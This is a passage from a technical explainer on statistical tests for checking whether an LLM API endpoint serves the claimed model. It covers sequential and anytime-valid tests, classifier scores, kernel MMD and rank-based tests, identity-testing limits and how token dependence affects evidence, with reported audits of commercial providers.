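A fixed $m$ wastes queries on easy cases. If the first eight responses are all "heads", the fair coin is already an unlikely explanation, and there is little reason to send 17 more. Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test, from the 1940s, lets the evidence decide when to stop. For a false-alarm target $\alpha$ and a miss target $\delta$, it works like this:

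1. Set an upper boundary at $\ln\frac{1-\delta}{\alpha}$ and a lower boundary at $\ln\frac{\delta}{1-\alpha}$. With both targets at 1%, these are +4.595 and −4.595, the logarithms of 99 and 1/99.
2. Start a running total at zero. After each response, add the log-likelihood ratio $\ln\frac{R(y)}{P(y)}$, which is +0.588 for "heads" and −1.609 for "tails".
3. Flag the endpoint if the total reaches the upper boundary, pass it if the total reaches the lower one, and otherwise send another query.

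The boundaries limit both kinds of error. When the total reaches the upper boundary, the responses so far are at least 99 times as probable under the substitute as under the claimed model. This holds for every run that ends there, so the probability of flagging an honest endpoint is at most 1/99 of the probability of flagging a substitute. The same argument at the lower boundary limits the probability of missing a substitute.

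The average number of queries is the average final total divided by the average change per query. On an honest endpoint, the total ends near −4.595 in 99% of audits and near +4.595 in 1%, which averages −4.50. Each query lowers the total by an average of 0.511, so the audit takes about 9 queries. On a substitute, each query raises the total by an average of 0.368, and the audit takes about 12 queries.

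These figures ignore overshoot, the amount by which the last response carries the total past a boundary. Counting every possible sequence of coin flips gives averages of about 10 and 13 queries, with a false-alarm probability of 0.8% and a miss probability of 0.6%. A fixed-length test needs 25 queries to get both errors below 1%. The sequential test saves queries only on average, and after 25 queries it is still undecided on about 3% of honest endpoints and 5% of substitutes. A verifier with a hard spending limit therefore has to stop some audits before the test reaches a decision.

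The advantage grows as the targets get stricter. A lower boundary at $-b$ limits the miss probability to about $e^{-b}$, and an honest endpoint takes about $b/\mathrm{KL}(P\|R)$ queries to reach it. The miss probability therefore falls exponentially at rate $\mathrm{KL}(P\|R)$ in the average number of queries on honest endpoints, and the false-alarm probability falls at rate $\mathrm{KL}(R\|P)$ in the average number on substitutes. Cutting both errors tenfold takes 4.5 more queries on an honest endpoint and 6.3 more on a substitute, compared with about 20 more at fixed length. *Second-Order Asymptotics of Sequential Hypothesis Testing* credits Wald and Wolfowitz with showing that these tests achieve both exponents at once. *On Error Exponents of Almost-Fixed-Length Channel Codes and Hypothesis Tests* (2020) also contrasts them with fixed-length tests, which reach the maximum exponent for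 one error only if the probability of the other stays constant. Sequential tests avoid Hoeffding's trade-off because they use extra queries on ambiguous runs, where a fixed-length test makes its mistakes.

### Why repeated checking causes false alarms

A verifier can't get these savings by running a fixed-length test after every response and stopping at the first positive result. The balanced coin test flags only 0.30% of honest endpoints when the verifier applies it once, after 35 queries. When the verifier applies it after every response, it flags more than half of them. A fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads on the first flip, a single head pushes the likelihood ratio above 1, and each later check adds another chance of a false positive.

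Tests that remain valid at any stopping time account for repeated looks in advance. *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (2024) explains the idea in terms of betting. The verifier starts with one unit of imaginary money and bets against the provider's honesty. With the coins, it can multiply its wealth by 1.8 after each "heads" and by 0.2 after each "tails". If the endpoint is honest, the average multiplier is ½(1.8 + 0.2) = 1, so the verifier can't expect to make money. By Ville's inequality, the chance that its wealth *ever* reaches $1/\alpha$ is at most $\alpha$. The verifier can therefore check its wealth as often as it likes and flag the endpoint if it reaches 20, with a false-alarm rate of at most 5%.

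If the substitute is answering, the logarithm of this wealth grows by KL(R‖P) = 0.368 per query on average, so it takes roughly 8 queries to reach 20. Cortinovis, Battaglia and Caron (2026), in *SLICE*, note that no other valid bet has a higher expected growth rate. But fast average growth doesn't guarantee a low miss probability by a set deadline. *The Type-II Error of Test Supermartingales* (2026) shows that by any given query, such a test is at least as likely to miss as the best fixed-length test with the same false-alarm limit, so its miss probability can't fall faster than the Chernoff–Stein exponent. Over a long audit, the coin bet's wealth stays below 20 if the share of "heads" stays below about 73%, so its miss probability falls at rate 0.112, well short of the Chernoff–Stein exponent of 0.511.

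In a recent experiment, Cortinovis and colleagues applied these methods to model audits. They collected 28,000 replies per prompt from each of two Qwen3 models, with 8 billion and 1.7 billion parameters. They then mixed the replies into simulated audits of 300 each and estimated what share came from the smaller model. A standard interval with a nominal 10% error rate, recomputed after every reply, excluded the true share at some point in up to 70% of audits. Their own anytime-valid intervals did so in at most 9%. When 30% of the replies came from the smaller model, the anytime-valid intervals ruled out an honest endpoint after a median of 5 queries. These two models were easy to tell apart, because the smaller one answered a request for random digits with "0123456789" 95% of the time and the larger one never did.

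Zhang, Zhang and Qin ran a betting test and a version of Wald's test with a 5% false-alarm target and a limit of 200 queries. The betting test raised false alarms on 0.45% of honest streams and Wald's test on 2.35%. When another model answered every request, the betting test stopped after about 8 queries for a different size of the same model and about 17 for a less similar model. Whether two models belong to the same family is therefore only a rough guide to how hard they are to tell apart on a particular prompt. In a harder test, 30% of the responses came from the same model at a different temperature, and the betting test flagged under 1% of the streams. A verifier who sees no flag after 200 queries can't tell whether the endpoint is honest or the difference is too small to detect.

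Their main audit nevertheless uses a pilot to fix the number of queries in advance, so that a client knows the price before the audit begins. An auditor can combine the two approaches by using the planned number as the limit for a sequential test.

### Choosing the next prompt

The verifier can also use the responses so far to decide what to ask next. Chernoff proposed a rule for this kind of problem in *Sequential Design of Experiments* (1959). At each step, the experimenter acts as if the most likely hypothesis so far were true, and chooses the experiment that would produce evidence for it against its alternatives fastest, as measured by KL divergence.

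Suppose the verifier has the original coin prompt and a second prompt with the probabilities swapped, so that the claimed model says "heads" with probability 0.9 and the substitute with 0.5. If the claimed model is answering, the original prompt yields 0.511 nats per query and the swapped one 0.368. If the substitute is answering, these figures are reversed. A verifier who uses the original prompt when the claimed model seems more likely, and the swapped one when the substitute does, soon gets 0.511 nats per query in either case. At 1% error targets, an audit of a substitute then takes about 9 queries instead of 12, ignoring overshoot and early wrong guesses. With many candidates, the most useful prompt is the one that best separates the likeliest model from its closest rival, and that prompt can change as the verifier rules models out.

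The false-alarm guarantee still holds when the verifier chooses prompts adaptively, as long as it fixes each prompt and bet before seeing the response, because every round is then still a fair game on an honest endpoint. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) uses this property to search for a system's failures rather than to identify the model. However, Chernoff's rule requires the verifier to know how every candidate model responds to every prompt it might send.

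## Testing without knowing the two distributions

Every test so far uses the likelihood ratio, which a verifier can compute only if it knows both distributions. For a coin flip, the verifier could estimate both from samples. But there are 100 million possible strings of eight random digits, so even after thousands of samples from the claimed model, the endpoint will mostly return strings the verifier has never seen. Practical audits therefore compare something simpler than the whole response, and each simplification can lose evidence.

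### Reducing a response to a score

IRIS, the audit that Zhang, Zhang and Qin describe in their preprint, replaces each response with a single number. It needs samples from the claimed model and from every substitute the verifier wants to name or plan for. It works like this:

1. Send a prompt for random digits or bits to the claimed model and to each candidate substitute many times (120 per model and prompt in their local experiments), and label each response with the model that wrote it.
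2. Convert each response into 179 numbers that describe its format, how often each symbol appears, which symbols follow which, how long the runs are, and how the symbols are spread over the positions.
3. Train a classifier on these numbers. It is a random forest, a set of 300 decision trees that vote on which model wrote a response, and it outputs an estimated probability for each model.
4. Score a response $y$ by the negative logarithm of the probability given to the claimed model, $s(y) = -\ln \hat{P}(\text{claimed} \mid y)$.
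5. Average the scores of the $m$ responses from the suspect endpoint, and flag the endpoint if the average is above a threshold.

A response scores 0.11 if the classifier gives it a 0.9 probability of coming from the claimed model, and 4.6 if that probability is 0.01. To set the threshold, the verifier takes batches of $m$ responses from the claimed model that the classifier didn't see in training, averages the scores in each batch, and picks the value that only a share $\alpha$ of these averages exceed. This step uses no samples from a substitute and doesn't require the classifier's probabilities to be accurate, so a poor classifier causes more misses but not more false alarms.

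Zhang, Zhang and Qin compare three exponents. $C$ is the Chernoff information between the full response distributions. $I_{\text{score}}$ is the Chernoff information between the two distributions of the score. $I_{\text{mean}}$ is the best exponent for a test that compares the average score with a fixed threshold, which is what IRIS does. They prove that

$$I_{\text{mean}} \le I_{\text{score}} \le C$$

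### What the score can lose

The second inequality is a case of data processing: nothing the verifier computes from a response can contain more evidence than the response itself. To prove it, put all responses with the same score into one group $g$, and let $P(g)$ and $R(g)$ be the group's total probabilities under the two models. For any $\lambda$ between 0 and 1,

$$\sum_{y \in g} P(y)^{1-\lambda} R(y)^{\lambda} \;\le\; P(g)^{1-\lambda} R(g)^{\lambda}$$

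To see why, divide both sides by the right-hand side. The left becomes a sum of $u_y^{1-\lambda} v_y^{\lambda}$, where $u_y = P(y)/P(g)$ and $v_y = R(y)/R(g)$ are the response's shares of its group. A weighted geometric mean is never larger than the matching arithmetic mean, so the sum is at most the sum of $(1-\lambda)u_y + \lambda v_y$. That equals 1, because the shares add up to 1 under each model. (Groups with zero probability under either model contribute nothing to either side.)

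Summing over the groups shows that, for every $\lambda$, $Z(\lambda)$ is at least as large for the score as for the full response. The same is therefore true of the minimum over $\lambda$, and taking minus the logarithm gives $I_{\text{score}} \le C$.

The two are equal when all responses with the same score also have the same likelihood ratio. At the other extreme, suppose the claimed model answers red, green or blue with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the substitute with probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3. A score that records only whether the answer was red has the same distribution under both models, so no number of queries scored this way can tell them apart.

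A perfect classifier trained on equal numbers of responses from just two models would lose no information at this stage. It would give the claimed model probability $P/(P+R)$, so the score would be $\ln(1 + R/P)$, which always rises with the likelihood ratio $R/P$. With more candidates, the score compares $P$ with all the substitutes combined, so two responses can get the same score even though one is much stronger evidence for a particular substitute.

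### What averaging can lose

The likelihood-ratio test adds up $\ln(R/P)$, while IRIS adds up $\ln(1+R/P)$, even with a perfect two-model classifier. When a response is much more likely under the substitute, the two values are nearly the same. When it is much more likely under the claimed model, $\ln(R/P)$ is a large negative number, but the IRIS score can't go below zero. Averaging the IRIS scores therefore gives too little weight to evidence for the claimed model.

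This loss is often small. Suppose the claimed model answers red, green or blue with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the substitute with probabilities 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. Then $C$ is 0.236 nats and $I_{\text{mean}}$ with a perfect classifier is 0.222 nats, so averaging reduces the exponent by about 6%. With only two possible answers, averaging loses nothing, because any score that differs between the two answers gives the same test as counting how often one of them appears.

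But Zhang, Zhang and Qin also give an example in which averaging destroys all the evidence. The score can be −1, 0 or 1:

| Score | Claimed model | Substitute |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.05 |

These two models are easy to tell apart because one rarely scores 0 and the other usually does. At $\lambda = \tfrac12$, $Z$ is 0.15 + 0.30 + 0.15 = 0.6, so $I_{\text{score}}$ is 0.511 nats. A verifier who counts zeros gets both error probabilities below 1% with five queries. But both distributions have mean zero, so the average score approaches zero for either model, and $I_{\text{mean}}$ is 0.

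More queries make the averaged test worse here. With one response, the average is just the score, and the verifier is wrong 10% of the time. With many responses, the two models' averages differ only in that the claimed model's typically falls about three times as far from zero. Even the best test based on this difference is wrong about 26% of the time.

Exactly equal means would be unlikely, but the loss can also be severe when the means differ. Zhang, Zhang and Qin find such cases in which $I_{\text{mean}}$ is about a thousandth of $I_{\text{score}}$. IRIS can detect the problem before the audit for substitutes in its library, but not for others, because it runs a pilot that measures how well the averaged score separates the labelled responses.

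### Comparing two sets of responses

A verifier who doesn't know which substitute to expect can still test whether two sets of responses come from the same distribution. *Model Equality Testing*, by Gao and colleagues, does this by comparing samples from the claimed model with samples from the endpoint. It doesn't need the model's weights or samples from any substitute. To check whether the model behind an endpoint has changed, the verifier can use earlier samples from the same endpoint as the reference.

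The test relies on a kernel, a function $k(y, y')$ that measures how similar two responses are. Gao and colleagues' preferred kernel counts the positions at which two responses to the same prompt have the same token. (The number of positions at which they differ is the Hamming distance.) The test statistic estimates the maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD:

$$\text{MMD} = \mathbb{E}\,k(y_P, y_P') + \mathbb{E}\,k(y_Q, y_Q') - 2\,\mathbb{E}\,k(y_P, y_Q)$$

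Here $y_P$ and $y_P'$ are separate responses from the claimed model, and $y_Q$ and $y_Q'$ are separate responses from the endpoint, whose distribution is $Q$. If the two distributions are the same, a response from the model and a response from the endpoint are on average as similar as two responses from the same source, and the MMD is zero. For the coins with "heads" probabilities 0.5 and 0.9, two flips match with probability 0.5 if both are of the first coin, 0.82 if both are of the second, and 0.5 if one is of each. The MMD is 0.5 + 0.82 − 2 × 0.5 = 0.32.

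An MMD estimate from finite samples won't be exactly zero even on an honest endpoint, so the verifier has to know how large it can get by chance. If the endpoint is honest, the labels "reference" and "endpoint" are interchangeable, so the verifier can shuffle them many times, recompute the MMD each time, and flag the endpoint if the original value is larger than, say, 95% of the shuffled ones. If the verifier can draw many extra samples from the claimed model, it can simulate honest audits instead, as Gao and colleagues did in their main experiments.

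The kernel determines which differences the test can find. A kernel that is 1 for identical responses and 0 otherwise can detect any difference with enough samples, but a small sample of long responses may contain no identical responses. The Hamming kernel also counts partial matches, so it works with fewer samples, but it only compares how often each token appears at each position. Suppose one model returns either two heads or two tails, with equal probability, and another flips two independent fair coins. Each position is "heads" half the time under both models, so the Hamming MMD is zero.

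Gao and colleagues tested five Mistral and Llama models on 25 prompts that asked them to continue a Wikipedia passage, with 50-token responses. They measured the Hamming test's power, the probability of flagging an altered model, with an average of 10 responses per prompt (250 in total) and a 5% false-alarm limit. The median power was 77.4% against quantization and watermarking. It was much lower against half-precision (fp16) copies, which differ very little from the original.

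Replacing the entire model was easier to detect. In a pool of 13 models, the test detected every swap in every trial, except for swaps between some Llama models, where power fell to about 75%. The test used characters instead of tokens, which is harder but necessary when models have different tokenizers.

Gao and colleagues audited 31 commercial endpoints and flagged 11. They used a 1% false-alarm limit and flagged an endpoint only if it differed from both the full-precision and the half-precision weights. Perplexity's endpoints failed on every set of prompts, while those of Azure, Deepinfra and Together.ai passed on all of theirs. The paper discloses that Liang, one of its three authors, is a co-founder of Together AI. Each audit cost less than a dollar.

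On the Wikipedia prompts, Perplexity's Llama-3 8B was about as far from Meta's weights as GPT-3.5-Turbo is. Its responses were less varied than the original's, which a lower sampling temperature could also produce, so the distance doesn't prove that Perplexity had swapped the model.

### Ranking each response against a local copy

The Hamming test sends each prompt about ten times, and a provider that notices the repetition could route those requests to the real model. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, avoid this by sending each prompt only once. They use ordinary user prompts, but the verifier must run a local copy of the claimed model and read its token probabilities. The test has four steps:

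1. Choose 100 prompts. For each, get one response from the endpoint and 100 from the local copy.
2. Score every response with the local copy. At each position, find the token's rank among all possible next tokens (1 for the most probable, 2 for the next), take the logarithm, and average over the response.
3. For each prompt, find the fraction of local responses that score below the endpoint's response, and break ties at random. If 93 score lower and 4 are tied, the result is a random number between 0.93 and 0.97.
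4. Check whether the 100 fractions are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

If the endpoint serves the claimed model, its response is one more draw from the local copy's distribution, so it is equally likely to take any place in the ranking. This holds for all prompts, even when their score distributions differ, so the verifier can pool 100 prompts with a single response to each. A substitute model that picks improbable tokens more often will push the fractions towards 1.

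For the last step, Zhu and colleagues use the Cramér–von Mises test. It sorts the $m$ fractions as $r_{(1)} \le \dots \le r_{(m)}$ and measures how far they are from an even spacing:

$$\omega^2 = \frac{1}{12m} + \sum_{i=1}^{m}\left(\frac{2i-1}{2m} - r_{(i)}\right)^2$$

For an honest endpoint, the test statistic exceeds 0.46 about 5% of the time. With 100 prompts, a substitute's statistic has a roughly even chance of exceeding 0.46 if the cumulative distribution of the substitute's fractions typically differs from uniform by 5 or 6 percentage points. Detecting a deviation half as large takes about four times as many prompts, the same scaling as for telling two similar coins apart.

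Pooling can also hide a difference. If a substitute's fractions all fall below 0.5 on half of the prompts and above 0.5 on the other half, the pooled set can look even. With one response per prompt, this test can't distinguish such a substitute from the genuine model.

Zhu and colleagues compared their test with the Hamming test, using 100 endpoint calls for each. They varied the share of responses from a quantized copy between 0 and 100% and averaged the power over that range. A test that always detected the copy, whatever its share, would score 1, and one that only raised false alarms at the 5% limit would score 0.05.

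| Quantized copy | Rank-based test | Hamming test |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, 4-bit | 0.642 | 0.625 |
| Mistral-7B, 4-bit | 0.586 | 0.500 |
| Gemma-2-9B, 4-bit | 0.392 | 0.214 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, 8-bit | 0.132 | 0.158 |
| Mistral-7B, 8-bit | 0.049 | 0.090 |
| Gemma-2-9B, 8-bit | 0.049 | 0.043 |

The rank-based test did no better than chance at detecting 8-bit copies of Mistral and Gemma, so a pass after 100 queries is weak evidence against that kind of change. It did much better at detecting hidden jailbreaking prompts, with scores from 0.86 to 0.90.

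On commercial endpoints, the rank-based test flagged Llama-3.2-3B in 96% of trials at Nebius and 99% at Novita. It flagged Gemma-2-9B at Nebius in 31% of trials, and an honest copy running on a different type of GPU in 6 to 9%.

The two tests gave different results for Mistral-7B on Hugging Face's API. The Hamming test flagged it in every trial, while the rank-based test flagged it in only 19%. Zhu and colleagues found that the API left out the space at the start of each response. This moved every character one position to the left, so the Hamming test compared each one with the wrong character. After they put the space back, the Hamming test's flag rate fell to 21%.

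Zhang, Zhang and Qin got the opposite ranking when they compared the two tests on six Qwen3 models by repeatedly asking for 16 random bits. With eight responses, the Hamming test scored a substitute as more suspicious than an honest endpoint 99% of the time, compared with 73% for the rank-based test. Repeating one prompt suits the Hamming test, which compares responses to the same prompt, but removes the variety of prompts that Zhu and colleagues' rank-based test relies on. Neither comparison shows that one test is better in general.

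### The cost of a guarantee against every substitute

These tests have good power against the changes tried in their papers, but no guarantee against others. When there are few possible responses, a test that works for any $R$ needs few extra queries. Hoeffding's test, from the 1960s, computes the KL divergence from the observed frequencies to $P$ and flags the endpoint if it is above a limit $r$. The probability of a false alarm then falls exponentially with the number of queries, at rate $r$. The probability of a miss falls at the best rate possible for that $r$, given by the trade-off formula for two known distributions, just as if the verifier knew $R$.

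Not knowing the two distributions increases the factors in front of the exponential. In the coin example, a verifier who doesn't know whether the substitute favours "heads" or "tails" has to test for both. With a 5% false-alarm limit and a 1% miss limit, it needs 23 queries instead of 18. But with $N$ possible responses, the standard bound on false alarms has a factor of $(m+1)^N$, so the bound is useless unless the number of queries $m$ is large compared with $N$.

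As an example with large $N$, suppose the claimed model returns 16 random bits, so that $N$ = 65,536 strings are equally likely. The substitute returns only strings from a fixed half of these, chosen at random. If the verifier knows which half, it can flag the endpoint when every response falls in that half. Seven queries are enough, because an honest endpoint would be flagged with probability 1/128 and the substitute would always be flagged. The Chernoff information is $\ln 2$, however long the strings are.

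If the verifier doesn't know which half of the strings the smaller model uses, a single response is no evidence, because any string could come from either model. The verifier can only use repeats, which are twice as frequent from a model with half as many strings. Repeats are rare until the number of queries $m$ is around $\sqrt N$, or 256. By a normal approximation, a test that counts repeated pairs needs about 2,000 queries to bring both error rates down to 1%. For eight random digits, it needs about 80,000.

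The general problem is called identity testing. The verifier knows $P$ and has to distinguish an honest endpoint from any distribution at least $\eta$ away in total variation distance, which is half the sum of $|P(y) - R(y)|$ over all responses. In the worst case, the number of queries needed to get both errors below $\delta$ is, up to a constant factor,

$$\frac{\sqrt{N \ln(1/\delta)} + \ln(1/\delta)}{\eta^2}$$

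In this bound, the $\ln(1/\delta)$ comes from the confidence required, as in the exponential law for known distributions. The $N$ comes from not knowing which responses would reveal a difference, and it grows exponentially with the length of the response. *Total Variation Distance Estimation in Autoregressive Models* (Price, Tian and colleagues, 2026) cites the same bound for strings of $L$ bits, which require on the order of $2^{L/2}$ samples. When $N$ is large, adding one random bit to each response raises the number of queries by 41%, as does tightening the error target from 1% to 0.01%. For responses of 250 tokens from Llama 3's vocabulary, $\sqrt N$ is about $10^{638}$.

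The Hamming and rank-based tests need only 100 to 250 queries because they detect only certain kinds of difference. Neither would detect the substitute that uses half of the 16-bit strings. Each position is still almost equally likely to be 0 or 1, and the claimed model gives every string the same probability, so ranking the strings doesn't help. Gao and colleagues expect detection to be easier in practice, because a language model usually gives most of the probability to a few tokens at each step.

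Another way to avoid needing exponentially many queries is to assume that the distribution has a simple structure. In *From Transformers to Weighted Automata*, Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues (2026) propose an identity test for distributions produced by weighted automata, machines with a finite number of states and a numerical weight on each transition. Their method for approximating a transformer by such a machine covers only single-layer models, which are much simpler than the models that providers sell.

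### Estimating the distance token by token

Price and colleagues avoid needing exponentially many queries by giving the verifier more access. It can choose any opening of a response and ask for the next token, whereas an ordinary query returns a whole response. They also aim to estimate the total variation distance between two models to within $\eta$, with 90% probability, rather than only reach a yes-or-no verdict.

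If the API returns all the next-token probabilities, the distance can be written as an average over responses from the claimed model:

$$\text{TV}(P,R) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim P}\left[\max\left(0,\; 1 - \frac{R(y)}{P(y)}\right)\right]$$

For the coins, "heads" contributes 0 and "tails" contributes 0.8, so the average is 0.4. The verifier draws a response of length $L$ and computes $R(y)/P(y)$ exactly by reading the probabilities at each of its $L$ steps. The quantity in the brackets is always between 0 and 1, so about $1/\eta^2$ responses are enough, or about $L/\eta^2$ queries. Price and colleagues prove that no method can do better by more than a constant factor.

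If the API only returns sampled tokens, the verifier has to estimate those probabilities. The paper's method then takes about $L^2 S/\eta^2$ queries, up to logarithmic factors, where $S$ is the largest number of tokens that either model might choose from at any step. Ignoring constant factors, 50-token responses with 20 possible tokens per step and an accuracy of 0.1 would take 5 million queries, compared with 5,000 when the API returns probabilities. The paper's best lower bound for sampled tokens is roughly $LS/\eta^2$, so a better method might reduce the number of queries by up to a factor of $L$.

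Both counts grow polynomially with length, much more slowly than $\sqrt N$. But an endpoint that only accepts a prompt and returns a complete answer doesn't offer this kind of access.

The distance also says something about how hard the two models are to tell apart. The lowest possible average error after one query is $\tfrac12(1 - \text{TV})$, and the Chernoff information satisfies

$$-\tfrac12 \ln\left(1 - \text{TV}^2\right) \;\le\; C \;\le\; -\ln(1 - \text{TV})$$

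A distance of 0.4 therefore puts $C$ between 0.087 and 0.511 nats, which gives only a rough idea of how many queries an audit will need. (The coins, which needed 24 queries for a 1% error, are near the bottom of this range, and the pair that needed only 8 is at the very top.)

Estimating a distance has a practical advantage over testing for equality, because two honest copies of a model can differ slightly. Price and colleagues compared different software routines for the attention step of the same model. For one pair, the estimated distance shrank towards the noise level as they averaged more repeated queries, so the two routines produced the same distribution. For another pair, it settled above zero. Given enough queries, an equality test would flag a provider for using one routine in that pair instead of the other, even if the provider was running the right weights. A verifier that estimates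 the distance can decide in advance how much deviation to accept.

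## Why the tokens of one response are not separate tests

A verifier that wants 16 coin flips from a model can ask for all of them in one request instead of sending 16 requests for one flip each. This is cheaper because APIs charge by the token and the verifier pays for the prompt only once. But the flips in one response are not independent, because the probability of each token depends on the tokens before it. The response can therefore provide much less evidence than 16 separate flips, or more.

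### What a longer response guarantees

Let $C(L)$ be the Chernoff information between the two models' distributions over the first $L$ tokens of a response to a fixed prompt. Zhang, Zhang and Qin prove three things about it:

- $C(L)$ never falls as $L$ grows.
- $C(L)$ is not generally $L$ times $C(1)$, and it can be larger or smaller.
- $m$ separate calls carry exactly $m\,C(L)$, the additivity that gives the exponential law.

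The verifier can always ignore the last token, so a longer response never makes the best possible test worse, but it can worsen a test that summarises the response with a poor score.

To see why the second statement is true, compare Chernoff information with KL divergence, which does add up over the tokens of a response:

$$\mathrm{KL}(P\|R) = \sum_{t=1}^{L} \mathbb{E}_{P}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(P(\cdot \mid y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})\,\|\,R(\cdot \mid y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})\big)\big]$$

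By the chain rule, the log-likelihood ratio of a whole response is the sum of the log-likelihood ratios of its tokens. The average of that sum is the sum of the tokens' averages, whether or not the tokens are independent.

Chernoff information is the logarithm of a sum of products, which doesn't split up in the same way. Let $Z_L(\lambda)$ be the sum from the definition of Chernoff information, taken over responses of $L$ tokens. For a given prefix (the tokens written so far), let $z_\lambda$ be the same sum taken over the next token only. Then

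$$Z_L(\lambda) = Z_{L-1}(\lambda) \times \mathbb{E}_M\big[z_\lambda(y_1,\dots,y_{L-1})\big]$$

where $M$ is the tilted distribution over prefixes, which favours those that are reasonably likely under both models. Since $z_\lambda$ is never above 1, a further token can't increase $Z$. But the evidence that it adds is minus the logarithm of an average, and the prefixes in that average are the ones that leave the verifier undecided. If the two models continue those prefixes in the same way, the next token adds almost nothing, however different the models are elsewhere.

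Zhang, Zhang and Qin give a two-bit example. The claimed model P writes "heads, heads" or "tails, tails" with probability ½ each, while the substitute R twice flips a coin that lands "heads" with probability 0.9. By the chain rule, KL(P‖R) is 0.511 nats for the first bit plus 1.204 for the second, which gives the exact total of 1.715 for the two bits. Adding Chernoff information bit by bit in the same way gives 0.112 + 1.204 = 1.316 nats, but the true value for both bits together is 0.347.

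The recipe goes wrong because it gives too much weight to responses that start with "tails". After "tails", the claimed model always repeats itself and the substitute does so only one time in ten, so the second bit provides 2.303 nats of evidence. But the verifier makes most of its mistakes on "heads, heads", which has probability 0.5 under one model and 0.81 under the other.

The true value of 0.347 is still more than two separate bits would give, which is 2 × 0.112 = 0.225. At each position, the models differ just as the original coins do, with "heads" probabilities of 0.5 and 0.9. The whole response also shows whether the bits agree. The claimed model's bits always agree, so a single disagreement proves substitution, and the substitute's bits disagree 18% of the time.

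### How dependence removes or adds evidence

Four invented pairs of models show how much the result can vary.

At every position, the claimed model writes "heads" with probability 0.5 and the substitute with probability 0.9, independently of the earlier bits. A 16-bit response then gives the same evidence as 16 one-bit queries, so $C(16)$ = 16 × 0.1124 = 1.80 nats. The average error after one such response is 2.8%.

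Each model chooses its first bit in the same way as before, then copies it to the other 15 positions. $C(16)$ is 0.112 nats, the same as for one bit, and the average error stays at 30% for a response of any length. If all 16 bits are "heads", a verifier who treats the copies as separate evidence will calculate that the response is $1.8^{16}$, or about 12,000, times as likely under the substitute. The correct ratio is 1.8, and an honest endpoint returns 16 "heads" half the time.

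**A shared refusal.** With probability 0.2, each model returns the same fixed refusal to generate random numbers. Otherwise it writes independent bits, again with "heads" probabilities of 0.5 and 0.9. The verifier learns nothing from the refusal about which model is answering. Even if every other response identified the model perfectly, the verifier's average error after one call would still be at least 0.2/2 = 10%. After $m$ calls, this minimum is $0.2^m/2$, since the verifier has to guess only if every call returned the refusal. That is 2% after two calls and 0.4% after three. In terms of Chernoff information, $Z$ can't fall below 0.2, so $C$ can't rise above $-\ln 0.2$ = 1.61 nats. $C$ is 1.10 nats for 16-bit responses and almost exactly 1.61 for 100-bit responses.

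Suppose both models start with "heads" or "tails" at equal probability. After that, the claimed model repeats its previous bit with probability 0.9, and the substitute with probability 0.5. The first bit gives no evidence about which model produced it. Each later bit is either a repeat or a change, and those outcomes are independent, with the same probabilities as the original coins. A 16-bit response contains 15 such outcomes, so $C(16)$ = 15 × 0.1124 = 1.69 nats.

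| Pair of models | $C$ for 1 bit | $C$ for 16 bits | As $L$ grows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent bits | 0.112 | 1.80 | grows without limit |
| Copied bits | 0.112 | 0.112 | stays at 0.112 |
| Shared refusal | 0.089 | 1.10 | stops at 1.61 |
| Different repetition | 0 | 1.69 | grows without limit |

Dependence removes evidence from the copying models because both depend on the past in the same way, so the later bits only repeat the first. When models depend on the past differently, dependence adds evidence, which a verifier can use only with a test that detects the difference. The Hamming test can't distinguish the models that differ only in repetition, but IRIS could do so easily because it also counts which symbols follow which.

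The copying models are an extreme case of a model that settles into one mode at the start of a response and stays in it. Suppose each model picks one of two writing styles at the start of a response, and the two models write identically within each style. The claimed model picks the first style half the time, and the substitute picks it 90% of the time. Even a response long enough to make the style certain reveals only one choice, so its Chernoff information can't exceed 0.112 nats. The verifier has to make another call to see a second choice.

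Real models behave similarly. In the audits by Cortinovis and colleagues, once the smaller Qwen3 model had begun its usual "0123456789", the remaining digits were nearly certain and gave little further evidence of which model had produced them.

### When the evidence keeps growing with length

The formula for $Z_L$ gives a simple sufficient condition. Suppose that for some fixed $\lambda$, the sum $z_\lambda$ over the next token is at most some number $z$ below 1 after every possible prefix. Each token then multiplies $Z$ by at most $z$, so $Z_L(\lambda) \le z^L$ and

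$$C(L) \ge L \ln(1/z)$$

If the two models' next-token probabilities always differ by at least some minimum amount, the evidence grows at least in proportion to the length of the response, however the tokens depend on each other. The copying models stop meeting this condition after the first bit, and the models with a shared refusal stop meeting it once the refusal has begun.

The condition is stricter than necessary, because the models could agree after some prefixes and still differ often enough. For Markov chains, where the next symbol depends only on the current one, a standard calculation gives the exact rate. Build a matrix with one row and one column per symbol:

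$$A_{ij}(\lambda) = P(j \mid i)^{1-\lambda}\,R(j \mid i)^{\lambda}$$

Adding one symbol to the response multiplies by this matrix once more. If every symbol can eventually lead to every other one through steps that both models allow, then after many multiplications $Z_L(\lambda)$ behaves like a constant times $\rho(\lambda)^L$, where $\rho(\lambda)$ is the matrix's largest eigenvalue. Therefore

$$\frac{C(L)}{L} \to -\ln \min_{0\le\lambda\le1} \rho(\lambda)$$

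This limit is positive unless the two models have the same transition probabilities. For the models that differ in repetition, it is 0.112 nats per bit. For the copying models, the matrix has 1s on the diagonal and 0s elsewhere, so "heads" never leads to "tails". The largest eigenvalue is therefore 1, and the limit is zero.

When each bit is only sometimes copied from the one before, evidence grows steadily but slowly. Suppose two models each copy their previous bit 90% of the time and otherwise flip a coin, which lands heads with probability 0.5 for one model and 0.9 for the other. Evidence then grows at 0.0066 nats per bit, so about 17 bits of a response give as much evidence as one independent flip. Growth is slow because the models flip a coin only once every ten bits on average, and the verifier often can't tell when they do, since the new flip may match the previous bit.

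After enough bits in a chain like this, the current bit is almost independent of the first. A language model can use everything in its context, including the opening words, so the verifier can't assume that later tokens are almost independent of early ones. The verifier also can't check the next-token condition for every prefix, at least through an API that returns only text.

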